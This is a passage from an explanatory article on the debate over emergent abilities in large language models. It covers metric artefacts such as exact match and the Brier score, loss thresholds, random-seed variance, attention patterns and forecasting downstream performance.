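Since then the parameter thresholds have fallen much further. In the 2022 results, beating chance on MMLU by a wide margin took at least 70 billion parameters. *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (2026) reports MMLU scores for the SmolLM2 family of small models: 25.2% at 135 million parameters, 25.0% at 360 million and 50.1% at 1.7 billion. Chance is 25%, so this family still shows a jump, but at a far smaller size. The compute threshold has fallen less. The 1.7-billion-parameter model was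 trained on about 11 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 10²³ FLOPs, roughly a third of GPT-3's compute.

A model's size alone also does not determine whether it passes. The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) gives scores on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the exam, of 47% for a model with 0.3 billion parameters and 24% for Google's Gemma 3 with 0.27 billion. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) estimated that the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance was halving about every three months. Better training probably accounts for much of this, but some of the newer models may also have seen more exam questions in their training data. In either case, a claim that an ability emerges at 70 billion parameters applies only to one family of models trained in one way.

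### How exact match can produce a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many jumps result from the choice of metric. Wei and colleagues had raised this possibility themselves, and the BIG-Bench team had noticed that some jumps disappeared when a metric gave partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues turned the idea into a mathematical model and tested it.

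The model starts from a scaling law. Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly with the number of parameters N:

loss per token = (N/c)^α, where c is a constant and α is negative

Since the loss on a token is −ln p, the probability of the correct token is:

p = e^(−loss)

Now suppose a correct answer consists of L tokens, and the metric is exact match, which gives 1 if the whole answer is right and 0 otherwise. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, then:

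exact-match accuracy ≈ p^L

expected number of wrong tokens ≈ L(1 − p)

For an answer of five tokens, these formulas give:

| Probability that each token is right | Loss per token | Exact-match accuracy | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 77% | 0.25 |

Exact match counts an answer as correct only if every token is right. If answers are five tokens long and errors are independent, a model that gets half its tokens right scores only about 3%. Raising per-token accuracy from 0.8 to 0.95 reduces the average number of wrong tokens per answer only from 1 to 0.25, but it raises the exact-match score from about 33% to 77%.

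Gaps between model sizes make the effect stronger. Suppose each model in a family has half the loss of the one before, starting at 1.6 per token. Their exact-match accuracies on five-token answers would be 0.03%, 2%, 14%, 37%, 61% and 78%. If a developer had trained only the first, second and fifth models, the plot would show two failures followed by a success, much like GPT-3's addition results, even though the loss followed a single scaling law.

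Tokens are not really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a missed carry can spoil several digits at once. If each of five tokens is right 80% of the time, exact-match accuracy could be anything from 0%, if the errors always fall in different answers, to 80%, if they always fall in the same ones. It would be 33% if the errors were independent. The formula shows how a smooth improvement can look abrupt, but it can't give an exact accuracy for a real task.

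Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, since the answer may be a single token. The metric gives full credit if the right option has the highest probability and none otherwise. With two options, raising the right one from 49% to 51% raises the score from 0 to 1. The same change lowers the Brier score, the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the truth, only from 0.26 to 0.24. Schaeffer, in Communications of the ACM's *Is It Possible to Truly Understand Performance in LLMs?*, compares this to basketball players who each take 100 shots and must make 90 to pass. A player who improves from 89 to 90 goes from failing to passing.

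A real test contains easy and hard questions, and models will not start answering all of them correctly at the same size, so the overall score usually rises more smoothly. For the score on a multiple-choice exam to jump, models have to start answering many of its questions correctly at about the same size, and the metric doesn't explain why they would.

### How small tests hide low accuracy

A test with 100 questions can't measure an accuracy of 0.2%. Suppose a small model gets each token of a five-token answer right with probability 0.3. Its exact-match accuracy is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, and on 100 questions it has a 78% chance of getting none right. A smaller model that gets each token right with probability 0.2 has an accuracy of 0.03%. The larger model is nearly eight times as accurate, but both will probably score zero, and a plot of their scores will look flat. With 10,000 questions,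 the expected number of correct answers would be about 24 for the larger model and 3 for the smaller one.

Giving models more attempts at each question can reveal low success rates, as can adding more questions. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and had them answer each question up to 100,000 times, until they got it right. Small models had success rates of around 1 in 100,000, which an ordinary test would score as zero, and the rates rose steadily with model size. The tasks included guessing a film from a row of emojis, which the BIG-Bench team had cited as a breakthrough.

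van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, made the questions easier instead. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, models in the family they studied stayed near zero until about 10²² FLOPs. When the prompt included a worked solution with half of its words blanked out, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs up scored above 7%, and larger models generally scored higher. Completing a half-finished solution is an easier task than solving the problem, so this doesn't show that the small models could already do the original task. But it does show that they differed in ways that their near-zero scores concealed.

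These results suggest that in many cases the scaling curve isn't flat before a jump. The long stretch that looked flat was part of what made emergence seem so strange.

### Testing the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first had four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, then scored the same outputs with two metrics. Under exact match, accuracy on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger. Under token edit distance, which counts the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to correct an answer, performance improved gradually. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

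Berti and colleagues object that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. They also point out that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the accuracies from the larger test on a logarithmic axis, where a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% looks modest.

Neither objection refutes the main claim, which is that the outputs improved gradually and that exact match made the improvement look abrupt. That can be true even if edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic, and the formula p^L also predicts a large rise in accuracy. But the evidence that the improvement was gradual is limited, since it comes from four models, with none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Berti and colleagues also note that the comparison between the curves and the formula was only qualitative.

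The second test covered the published BIG-Bench results. Schaeffer and colleagues reasoned that if emergence were a property of models and tasks, it should appear under any sensible metric. They found possible jumps under at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics. Over 92% of the emergent abilities in a list Wei had labelled by hand appeared under either exact match or the all-or-nothing multiple-choice metric.

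To search for jumps automatically, they used a score from the BIG-Bench paper. It is roughly the difference between the best and worst results in a model family, divided by the median step from one model to the next. A score above 100 counts as a jump, a threshold that Berti and colleagues consider too strict. Results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four successive models look like a jump, but the range is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the score is only 8.5. If chance alone makes the small models' results differ by a point or more, no jump can exceed the threshold, because the range can't be larger than 100 points. The hand-labelled list avoids this problem, but its 92% would mean less if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics.

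Rescoring the same outputs is a more direct check, and Google had released LaMDA's outputs for BIG-Bench. Schaeffer and colleagues took multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's score jumped and recalculated the results with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. Berti and colleagues reply that the check covered only three tasks, and that one of them, on Swahili proverbs, hadn't shown a jump before the rescoring.

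The Brier score has the same weakness as the loss. The overconfident guesser described earlier, which always puts 99% on one of two options, has an average Brier score of 0.49, while a model that puts 50% on each has 0.25. Much of a smooth improvement in the Brier score may therefore come from less confident guessing, so it doesn't prove that a model was gradually learning the task.

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in networks that process images, where nobody had reported emergent abilities. They trained networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly with size. When they changed the metric to the share of images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the curve jumped. They got the same effect with networks that classify handwritten characters by giving credit only if the network classified every image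 in a group correctly. In an interview with AIhub, *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024), Miranda likened this to an intervention in an experiment, because only the metric changed. These experiments prove that a metric can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model.

Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that a few combinations of task, metric and model family will look like sudden jumps by chance. BIG-Bench has about 220 tasks, each with about 40 metrics, and researchers have applied it to about 10 model families, which makes tens of thousands of combinations.

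The paper concludes that some of the abilities people had called emergent appear to be mirages, and it states that it does not claim language models cannot have emergent abilities. Schaeffer went further in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), where he said of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." The experiments don't support this, because they explain past jumps but don't yet provide a method for predicting new ones.

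### Exact answers and advance warning

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepts that performance on some tasks improves smoothly under a softer metric, but argues that emergence is still important. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but it is no more useful, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary.

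Miranda answers that schools do give partial credit. A student who forgets to carry a one still gets some marks, because the teacher doesn't conclude from the slip that the student can't do mathematics. Partial credit is a better measure than exact match of what a student or a model has learned so far, but exact match better measures whether anyone can rely on the answer.

Boaz Barak argues in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023) that much real reasoning takes a series of steps that must all succeed, so the sharp curve describes what users will experience. He adds that people often don't know how to break a task into steps until they have solved it. Before that, they can't measure each step's success rate and multiply the rates to estimate success on the whole task.

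Wei's other main reply is that a softer metric would be very valuable if it let someone forecast exact-match accuracy from small models. He and his coauthors had found in 2022 that the loss improved before the scores did, but this hadn't helped them predict when the scores would rise. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly told Quanta Magazine that Schaeffer and colleagues don't explain how to predict which metrics will show a jump, or when, so the abilities remain unpredictable.

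Wei was describing research as of 2023. Some later attempts at forecasting have succeeded and others have failed, and one success directly meets his demand. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave hints to small models that scored near zero on GSM8K without them, and used the results to forecast a large model's unaided score to within three percentage points. The small models had a thousandth of the large model's compute.

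Wei also argues that smoother metrics don't remove every jump. On a task that involves converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, LaMDA's loss has a sharp kink. He and his co-authors had also rescored three tasks with metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, and the jumps remained. The rescoring is weaker evidence, because Schaeffer and colleagues showed that both metrics can themselves change sharply. The standard version of BLEU, for instance, gives zero to any answer, however good, that doesn't share a run of four words with the reference. The kink in the loss is harder to dismiss, and other researchers have since found jumps in controlled training runs that remain under continuous metrics.

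Two more of Wei's examples involve curves that cross or reverse. Writing out intermediate steps makes small models worse and large models better, which he calls a qualitative change. But steady improvement on each step can produce this too. Suppose a model that answers directly is right 20% of the time, whatever its size, and a model that writes out its work must get five steps right. The second model is right 3% of the time when each step succeeds half the time, and 33% of the time when each step succeeds 80% of the time. On some other tasks, accuracy falls over several model sizes and then rises sharply. Exact match can't cause that by itself, because p^L never falls while p is rising, so the models' answers must have got worse before they got better.

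Hu and colleagues found another pattern that the formula can't explain. They proved that if every step of a task improves according to its own power law, the whole task improves more and more slowly relative to a single power law, because the hardest step increasingly limits it. They tested eight BIG-Bench tasks in which a model has to pick up an unusual rule from examples. On five of them, progress sped up as the models grew. On the other three, the smallest models succeeded too rarely to measure. They suggest that a network may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that a better one takes over as the network grows. The evidence is limited to 20 questions per task and models of up to 2.4 billion parameters, and they tested this suggestion only by fitting a curve. The results still show that a smooth curve can be hard to extrapolate.

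Wei concedes that the curves would probably be continuous if someone trained models at every possible size, since adding one parameter to a million is unlikely to turn failure into success. His main point is that people can't predict the rise from the flat part of the curve. The measurements of very low success rates weaken that claim, because they show a slope where the plots looked flat.

Schaeffer and colleagues establish that a jump in exact-match accuracy is weak evidence of a sudden change inside a model. Wei establishes that a model may have a useful ability that the next smaller one lacks, and that in 2022 nobody could reliably predict when this would happen. Both can be true of the same curve. GPT-3's addition probably improved gradually with model size, yet only the largest version was useful for adding numbers. Most of the 2022 curves don't show emergence in the sense of a model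 reorganising internally, but many do show a larger model doing something useful that smaller ones in its family could not.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

Another explanation is that the jumps are real, but many of them come from better in-context learning, which means working out a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the model's parameters. Most of the 2022 tests put solved examples in the prompt, so the models may have improved at this one skill rather than acquired dozens of separate abilities. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends removing such examples as one of the checks that any claim of emergence should survive.

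Berti and colleagues report that in 2023 Sheng Lu and colleagues tested models from four families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks, separating the effect of examples in the prompt from that of training on instructions. Without examples, the models did only slightly better than random guessing on 20 of the tasks. The two exceptions were a test of knowledge about Hinduism, which depends mostly on memory, and a test of grammar with made-up words, which depends on knowing how language works. Lu and colleagues concluded that in-context learning accounts for the apparent emergence of reasoning abilities, and that training on instructions improves performance without producing genuine reasoning.

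This would explain why several of the jumps in GPT-3 and LaMDA, including those in arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, occur at around the same scale. But in-context learning can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3 could use examples well enough to start adding three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters and still failed Word in Context at 175 billion.

Besides giving a model a way to learn the task, the examples show a base model what form its answer should take. A drop to chance when they are removed could therefore mean that the model had learned the task from the examples, or that it already had the ability and the examples brought it out. Models trained to follow instructions should need less of this guidance, so their failures are more informative than those of base models.

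The models in the study are also old. Berti and colleagues doubt that its conclusions apply to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.7% on a set of PhD-level science questions. Such models now routinely solve problems without being shown solved examples. Lu and colleagues may still be right about GPT-3, but not all language models depend on examples in the prompt.

In-context learning is itself an ability that large models have and small ones mostly lack, at least in the families that Wei and colleagues examined. Working out an unfamiliar rule from four examples and applying it to a new case would count as reasoning in the behavioural sense. If Lu and colleagues are right, there are fewer emergent abilities than the 2022 list suggests, but in-context learning remains one of them and still needs an explanation.

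## Training experiments: loss thresholds, random seeds and attention patterns

Most scaling curves compare finished models of different sizes, with one training run per size. They can't show when a model acquired an ability during training, or whether a second run of the same size would have acquired it too. To find out, researchers train many models under controlled conditions and test copies of each model, called checkpoints, saved during training.

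### Loss thresholds

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their pre-training loss instead of their size. They trained three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 models with 300 million to 6 billion parameters on 33 to 500 billion tokens. They used the same basic design, the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and the same 12 tests for all the models.

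Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size and however long they had trained. When they plotted the scores against compute instead of loss, the three largest models followed separate curves on most tests.

Scores on eight of the tests, including general knowledge and reading comprehension, improved from the start of training. The other four tests were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the GSM8K word problems in English and Chinese. Scores on these stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed as the loss fell further.

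Du and colleagues therefore propose a new definition, in which an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. If η is the threshold and L the loss, then:

performance above chance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

Here f(L) rises as the loss falls. For a fixed amount of training text, the loss depends on the number of parameters N through a scaling law, L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where N₀ is a constant. The ability should therefore appear once the model is larger than:

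N = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Since α is small, a slight difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in model size. If α is 0.1, cutting the part of the loss above the floor by 10% takes nearly three times as many parameters. Widely spaced model sizes can therefore make the threshold look like a jump. The training curves show a less abrupt change, staying flat until the loss falls to 2.2 and then rising gradually.

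Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics to check whether the metric caused the bend. The probability of the correct option began to improve at the same threshold as accuracy. The Brier score was already improving before that threshold, which might suggest that the models had been learning the task all along.

But a model's Brier score can improve just because it guesses less confidently. Du and colleagues add up the squared errors over all four options, so a model that ignores the question and gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The models didn't score below 0.75, and so didn't beat guessing, until their loss reached the threshold.

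Du and colleagues apply the same check to the LaMDA results that Schaeffer and colleagues rescored. They suspect that those Brier scores were averaged over the options. If so, guessing would score between 0.16 and 0.25, depending on the task, and only the largest LaMDA model did better. They take this as support for emergence.

The figure of 2.2 doesn't carry over to models that split text into tokens differently or were trained on other text. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on the number of tokens. If a model's penalties over a passage of 250 tokens add up to 550, the loss is 2.2. If another program splits the same passage into 200 longer tokens, the loss is 2.75, even if the model predicts the passage equally well. Some kinds of text are also more predictable than others, so a different training mixture would give different losses.

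The evidence for the threshold is also limited, because only three training runs show the climb below 2.2. The 28 smaller models all stayed close to chance on the four tests. Du and colleagues found that loss predicted scores on other tests in two more model families, Meta's LLaMA and the research suite Pythia. But they lacked the LLaMA checkpoints needed to look for a threshold, and even the largest Pythia model didn't beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K.

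Models with equal loss can differ in ability when their training method or data differs. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in weight decay, a setting that discourages large parameters during pre-training. In three of the five groups of models, some with a lower pre-training loss did worse than others with a higher one after further training on reasoning tasks. Berti and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Elhady and colleagues in which two models predicted text equally well but differed greatly in their abilities.

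Loss predicts when an ability will appear more reliably in simple settings where only model size varies. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), models of several sizes learned to recall and continue sequences they had seen earlier in their input. The larger models learned from fewer examples, but the abilities appeared at nearly the same loss at every size. The main exception was the smallest model, which acquired one ability at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others did.

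One possible cause of thresholds is competition for a model's limited capacity. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Gu and colleagues, who mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text. When the biographies made up less than a certain share of the mixture, the models memorised almost none of them, even after training on each fact thousands of times. Model size had a similar threshold, and both thresholds appeared in the loss as well as in accuracy. On this account, training allocates capacity where it lowers the total loss most, so a rare subject gets almost none until the model is large enough or the subject is common enough.

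### Training runs that fall into two clusters

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues tested how much a model's performance depends on its random seed. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. They also trained models to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 30 steps and tested them on sequences of 60, using 250 seeds per size. At many sizes the scores formed two clusters, with some runs handling the longer problems well and others failing on most of them.

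A gradual change in the share of successful runs can therefore look like a jump. Suppose that a successful run scores 90% and a failed one scores 0%, and that success becomes more likely as models grow:

| Model | Share of runs that succeed | Average score over many runs | Scores in one possible set of single runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| Second | 40% | 36% | 0% |
| Third | 60% | 54% | 90% |
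| Largest | 90% | 81% | 90% |

The average score rises steadily with model size, but anyone who trained only one model of each size would probably see a sudden jump. With these numbers, about 68% of such sets of four models show a single jump from 0% to 90%. In 28%, the scores go up and down, and in the rest all four models succeed or all four fail. The size at which the jump occurs also depends on chance, so it could differ in a second set of runs.

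The addition results followed this pattern. As the models grew, the most common score jumped, while the share of successful runs and the average score of those runs mostly rose gradually. There was also a real minimum size, since highly successful runs appeared suddenly once the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. With one run per size, researchers can easily mistake the size at which success becomes likely for this minimum.

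Exact match did not cause the clusters. Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a continuous measure, and the addition runs still formed two groups. Like exact match, this measure gives the whole answer a bad score if a single token is bad. But they also found clusters under ordinary loss in experiments on grammar and MMLU.

The clusters may also explain some curves that fall before they rise, a pattern that exact-match scoring alone can't produce. In the counting task, the average score fell and then rose as the models got wider. The successful runs kept improving as width increased, but fewer runs succeeded at some of the larger widths.

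In the grammar experiment, the two clusters corresponded to different rules. Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb, and a simpler one, which moves the first auxiliary. They then tested the models on sentences where the two rules give different questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the simpler rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Most of the six-layer models followed the correct rule on every test sentence, but some followed the simpler rule on every one. Models of the same size trained on the same data can therefore do equally well on familiar examples but learn different rules.

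Scores on standard benchmarks vary much less between runs. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied ten runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. On the tests where every size beat chance, only two of the 50 runs stood out, and both had sudden spikes in loss during training. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting weights. The standard deviation of their final scores was about two percentage points or less on every benchmark.

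But runs with similar total scores can give different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how often two runs of the same size chose the same options, and found agreement of only about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two runs may still get the same total on a broad exam if each has acquired a skill the other lacks. Stable benchmark scores don't rule out clusters in narrow skills, but they suggest that luck has little effect on a model's overall performance.

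### Learning the answer format

Training hundreds of large models from scratch would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues looked for clusters using an existing one. They made 80 copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and reset the last attention layer and the output layer of each to random values, using a different seed each time. They then trained each copy further on news articles mixed with exam questions like those in MMLU.

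When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the copies split into two groups, one scoring near 0% on MMLU and the other 25% or more. The loss on the exam also showed more than one cluster, but the loss on the training text formed a single smooth cluster and would not have revealed the split. With 5% exam questions, most copies stayed near 0%, and with more than 20%, they all reached about 25% or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter version consistently reached that level with 10% exam questions.

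Random guessing on a four-option exam scores about 25%, so the models that scored 0% weren't producing valid answers. A model that scores 25% may have learned to give a letter but still be choosing it at random. Most of the gap between the groups therefore reflects the answer format, and only scores clearly above 25% show that a copy had also recovered some knowledge. The lower layers started with what they had learned in Qwen's original training, so the experiment shows more about how models relearn to answer than about how they first acquire knowledge.

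Madaan and colleagues separated the effect of question format from the models' knowledge more directly. The standard version of MMLU lists four options and asks for a letter. Their alternative omits the list, and the researchers check which answer text the model assigns the highest probability. After 210 billion tokens of training, their ten 7-billion-parameter models averaged 25.9% on the standard version, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and 37.5% on the alternative. The models had learned something about the answers that the standard score didn't show.

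They then trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer. At around 800 billion tokens, its score on the standard version jumped, in both accuracy and the probability of the correct answer, and overtook its score on the alternative version. The jump therefore appears even with a continuous metric, but much of it may come from learning to connect answers with letters. This skill is useful in itself, since a model that sees all the options can compare them. Meta's Llama 3 70B scored 78.7% on the standard version and 60.6% on the alternative.

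The same cause may explain part of the threshold that Du and colleagues found on MMLU and C-Eval. It can't explain all of it, because scores on GSM8K, where the answers are numbers, improved at the same loss, and scores on RACE, a reading test with prompts similar to MMLU's, improved from the start of training. Du and colleagues think the four tests that improved late are harder, which is compatible with this explanation.

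### Grokking and induction heads

Researchers had already studied sudden learning in much smaller networks. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues trained networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The networks soon got the training problems right but stayed near chance on new ones. Long afterwards, their accuracy on new problems rose sharply, a delayed generalisation that Power and colleagues called "grokking".

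*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Neel Nanda and colleagues later worked out what such a network had learned. It added numbers using trigonometric identities, a general procedure that works on problems outside its training data. The procedure had formed gradually while the test scores were still poor. The scores jumped when the network came to rely on this procedure and discarded its memorised answers. A sudden improvement in behaviour can therefore follow a gradual change inside the network, even when that change produces a new method.

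Grokking experiments are a poor model of pre-training, though. The networks are trained on a small set of problems many times, while 93.4% of the documents in Du and colleagues' training data were never repeated. Barez and colleagues conclude that nobody has shown that the quantitative results apply to large language models.

Another early example involves attention. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads. At each position in a text, a head gives a weight to each token so far and combines information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. During training, each head learns an attention pattern, meaning which tokens it gives the most weight.

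In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues described induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared before. If the text is A B C A B, an induction head gives weight to the token that followed the earlier B, which makes C more likely to come next. In the models they studied, these heads formed within a short period, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. Over the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, which Olsson and colleagues measured by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. The overall loss curve had only a small bump.

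To test whether these attention heads caused the improvement, researchers changed the architecture to let one layer do what normally takes two. One-layer models then gained an ability to learn from context that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models gained it earlier. This explains part of in-context learning, but continuing a repeated sequence is much easier than working out an unfamiliar rule from four examples. Barez and colleagues report later work in which other kinds of heads come to do most of that harder task. They also cite a study in which many heads improved gradually but their combined effect appeared suddenly.

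### Attention patterns as a bottleneck

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) linked the random seeds to attention. They examined ten runs at each of the five Pythia sizes that van der Wal and colleagues studied, and looked for the first checkpoint that answered a given prompt correctly. One prompt listed some numbers and then repeated the list without its last number, which the model had to supply. Another mentioned Mary and John, and the model had to work out which of them was receiving something.

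Some of the smaller models never learned to complete the repeated list, but all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied widely between seeds. Within a single run, the probability of the correct token, which is a continuous metric, stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Most checkpoints are 1,000 training steps apart, less than 1% of the run, so the change may have been gradual within that gap but was fast compared with the rest of training.

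At the same time, some attention heads developed recognisable patterns. In the list task, one head began to attend to the previous token and another to the token to copy. In the task with two names, a head that had given a lot of weight to "John" moved most of it to "Mary", the correct answer.

Baherwani and colleagues tested whether these patterns mattered by copying them from the later checkpoint into the one just before the jump, leaving everything else unchanged. They first copied one head's pattern at a time, then inserted the patterns of the 16 heads that had most increased the probability of the correct token. This gave the earlier checkpoint most of the later one's ability. The earlier checkpoint mainly lacked information about which tokens to attend to, and already had nearly everything else it needed to answer.

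This is stronger evidence than the two changes happening together, but the tasks make the result less surprising. When the answer is a word already in the prompt, directing the network's attention to that word nearly gives it the answer. Baherwani and colleagues also chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they used to measure the improvement. Across several examples of the list task, the 410-million-parameter models used some of the same heads, but far from all of them. The sets of important heads overlapped by about 23% on average, compared with about 5% for randomly chosen heads.

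Artificial tasks helped explain why attention patterns can be hard to learn. In one, a model saw 16 random bits and had to predict 16 more. Each output bit depended on whether the number of ones among three particular input bits was odd or even. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped sharply each time the model learned the rule for another output bit.

In this task, if a head attends to two of the right bits but misses the third, the output is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. The loss therefore gives training little guidance until all three are found, and there are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16. When Baherwani and colleagues pushed the heads towards the right bits, the model learned almost at once and the flat stretches disappeared. So a sudden jump can come from the task, even when performance is measured by the loss.

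Longer inputs also made learning harder. In a second task, each cell in a row changed according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. Models learned this with up to 256 cells, but with 512 they made no progress in 10,000 training steps. The relevant cells were harder to find in a longer row, although the rule was no more complicated. Models given the correct attention pattern started learning after about 100 steps, however long the row was.

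Models with more heads did better on both tasks, possibly because each head has a separate chance of learning the pattern. If each head had a 5% chance of learning it in a given period, the chance that at least one would do so is 34% for a model with 8 heads and 81% for a model with 32. Heads in a real model don't learn independently, but the example shows how a steady increase in size could make success steadily more likely, even though each run either succeeds or fails.

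Sudden learning of this kind can occur while the overall loss falls smoothly. In 2023 Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed that a model learns many separate skills, each abruptly but at different times, so their combined effect on the loss is smooth. Baherwani and colleagues found that even different examples of the same task became solvable at different points in training, so a score on a test with many questions could improve gradually even though each answer changed suddenly.

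For some skills, the probability of the correct answer does not change abruptly. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) trained small models on eight tasks, including sorting and multiplication. On every task, accuracy took 3 to 15 times as long to pass 50% as the log-probability of the correct answer took to pass its midpoint.

### How far results from small models reach

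Baherwani and colleagues tested only models with fewer than a billion parameters, on elementary tasks. Larger models reliably learn to complete a repeated list, so changing the random seed would probably not affect whether they learn it. It is unclear whether harder skills depend on the seed in larger models. Zhao and colleagues' results on MMLU are consistent with such a dependence, but they come from partly reset models with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

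The experiments with larger models leave this open. All ten of Madaan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models were still near chance on the standard version of MMLU when training ended, so none had reached the point where runs might diverge. Their 13-billion-parameter model did reach that point, but they trained only one model of that size. Du and colleagues trained models with up to 32 billion parameters, also with one run per size. To look for clusters in the largest models, a developer would have to train the same model many times, at a size where some runs succeed and others fail.

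It is also uncertain whether attention is the main obstacle to harder abilities. To solve a word problem, a model must find the relevant numbers, choose the right operations and carry them out in order, and any of these skills could be the last to develop. Inserting attention patterns from a later checkpoint would help identify the obstacle, but Baherwani and colleagues haven't tried this on word problems. Du and colleagues also warn against extrapolating their thresholds, since models with still lower loss may not pass new ones.

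## Forecasting tests: predicting an ability before it appears

Under the 2022 definition, an ability is emergent only if nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from smaller models. The most direct test is to write down a prediction before training the larger model, then compare it with the result.

Fitting a smooth curve to known results proves much less than predicting results in advance. Researchers can choose the metric, formula and tasks after seeing the scores, and several curves may fit the known points but predict different values for the next one. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted an ordinary S-shaped curve to the scores of the two smallest models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on AIME, a mathematics competition. The curve predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score nearly 100%, but it scored 12%. The smaller models' scores were so close to zero that they barely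 constrained the curve.

Forecasts of the loss do well on this test. The model card for Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, one of a series of open models called Delphi, describes a forecast the developers registered in advance. It predicted the final loss of the largest Delphi model to within 0.2%, using 1/300 of the compute used to train that model.

OpenAI made similar forecasts for programming ability. Before GPT-4 finished training, the company registered predictions of its success rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the forecasts were accurate except on the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. The method relied on smaller models solving problems often enough for their success rate to be measured, so it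 could predict how fast an ability would improve, but not when a missing one would appear.

The same report describes a task on which extrapolation would have given the wrong prediction. The task, Hindsight Neglect, tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by its outcome. Scores had been falling as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### How multiple choice loses predictability

If the loss is so predictable, it is puzzling that exam scores are not. In written answers, accuracy falls steeply with the number of tokens that must all be right, but someone who could forecast the probability of each token could still forecast the accuracy. Multiple-choice tests have a further problem, which Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced by following the calculation of a score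 step by step:

log-probability of the correct option → probability of the correct option → its share among the listed options → right or wrong

The share in the third step is:

share = p(correct option) / sum of p over all listed options

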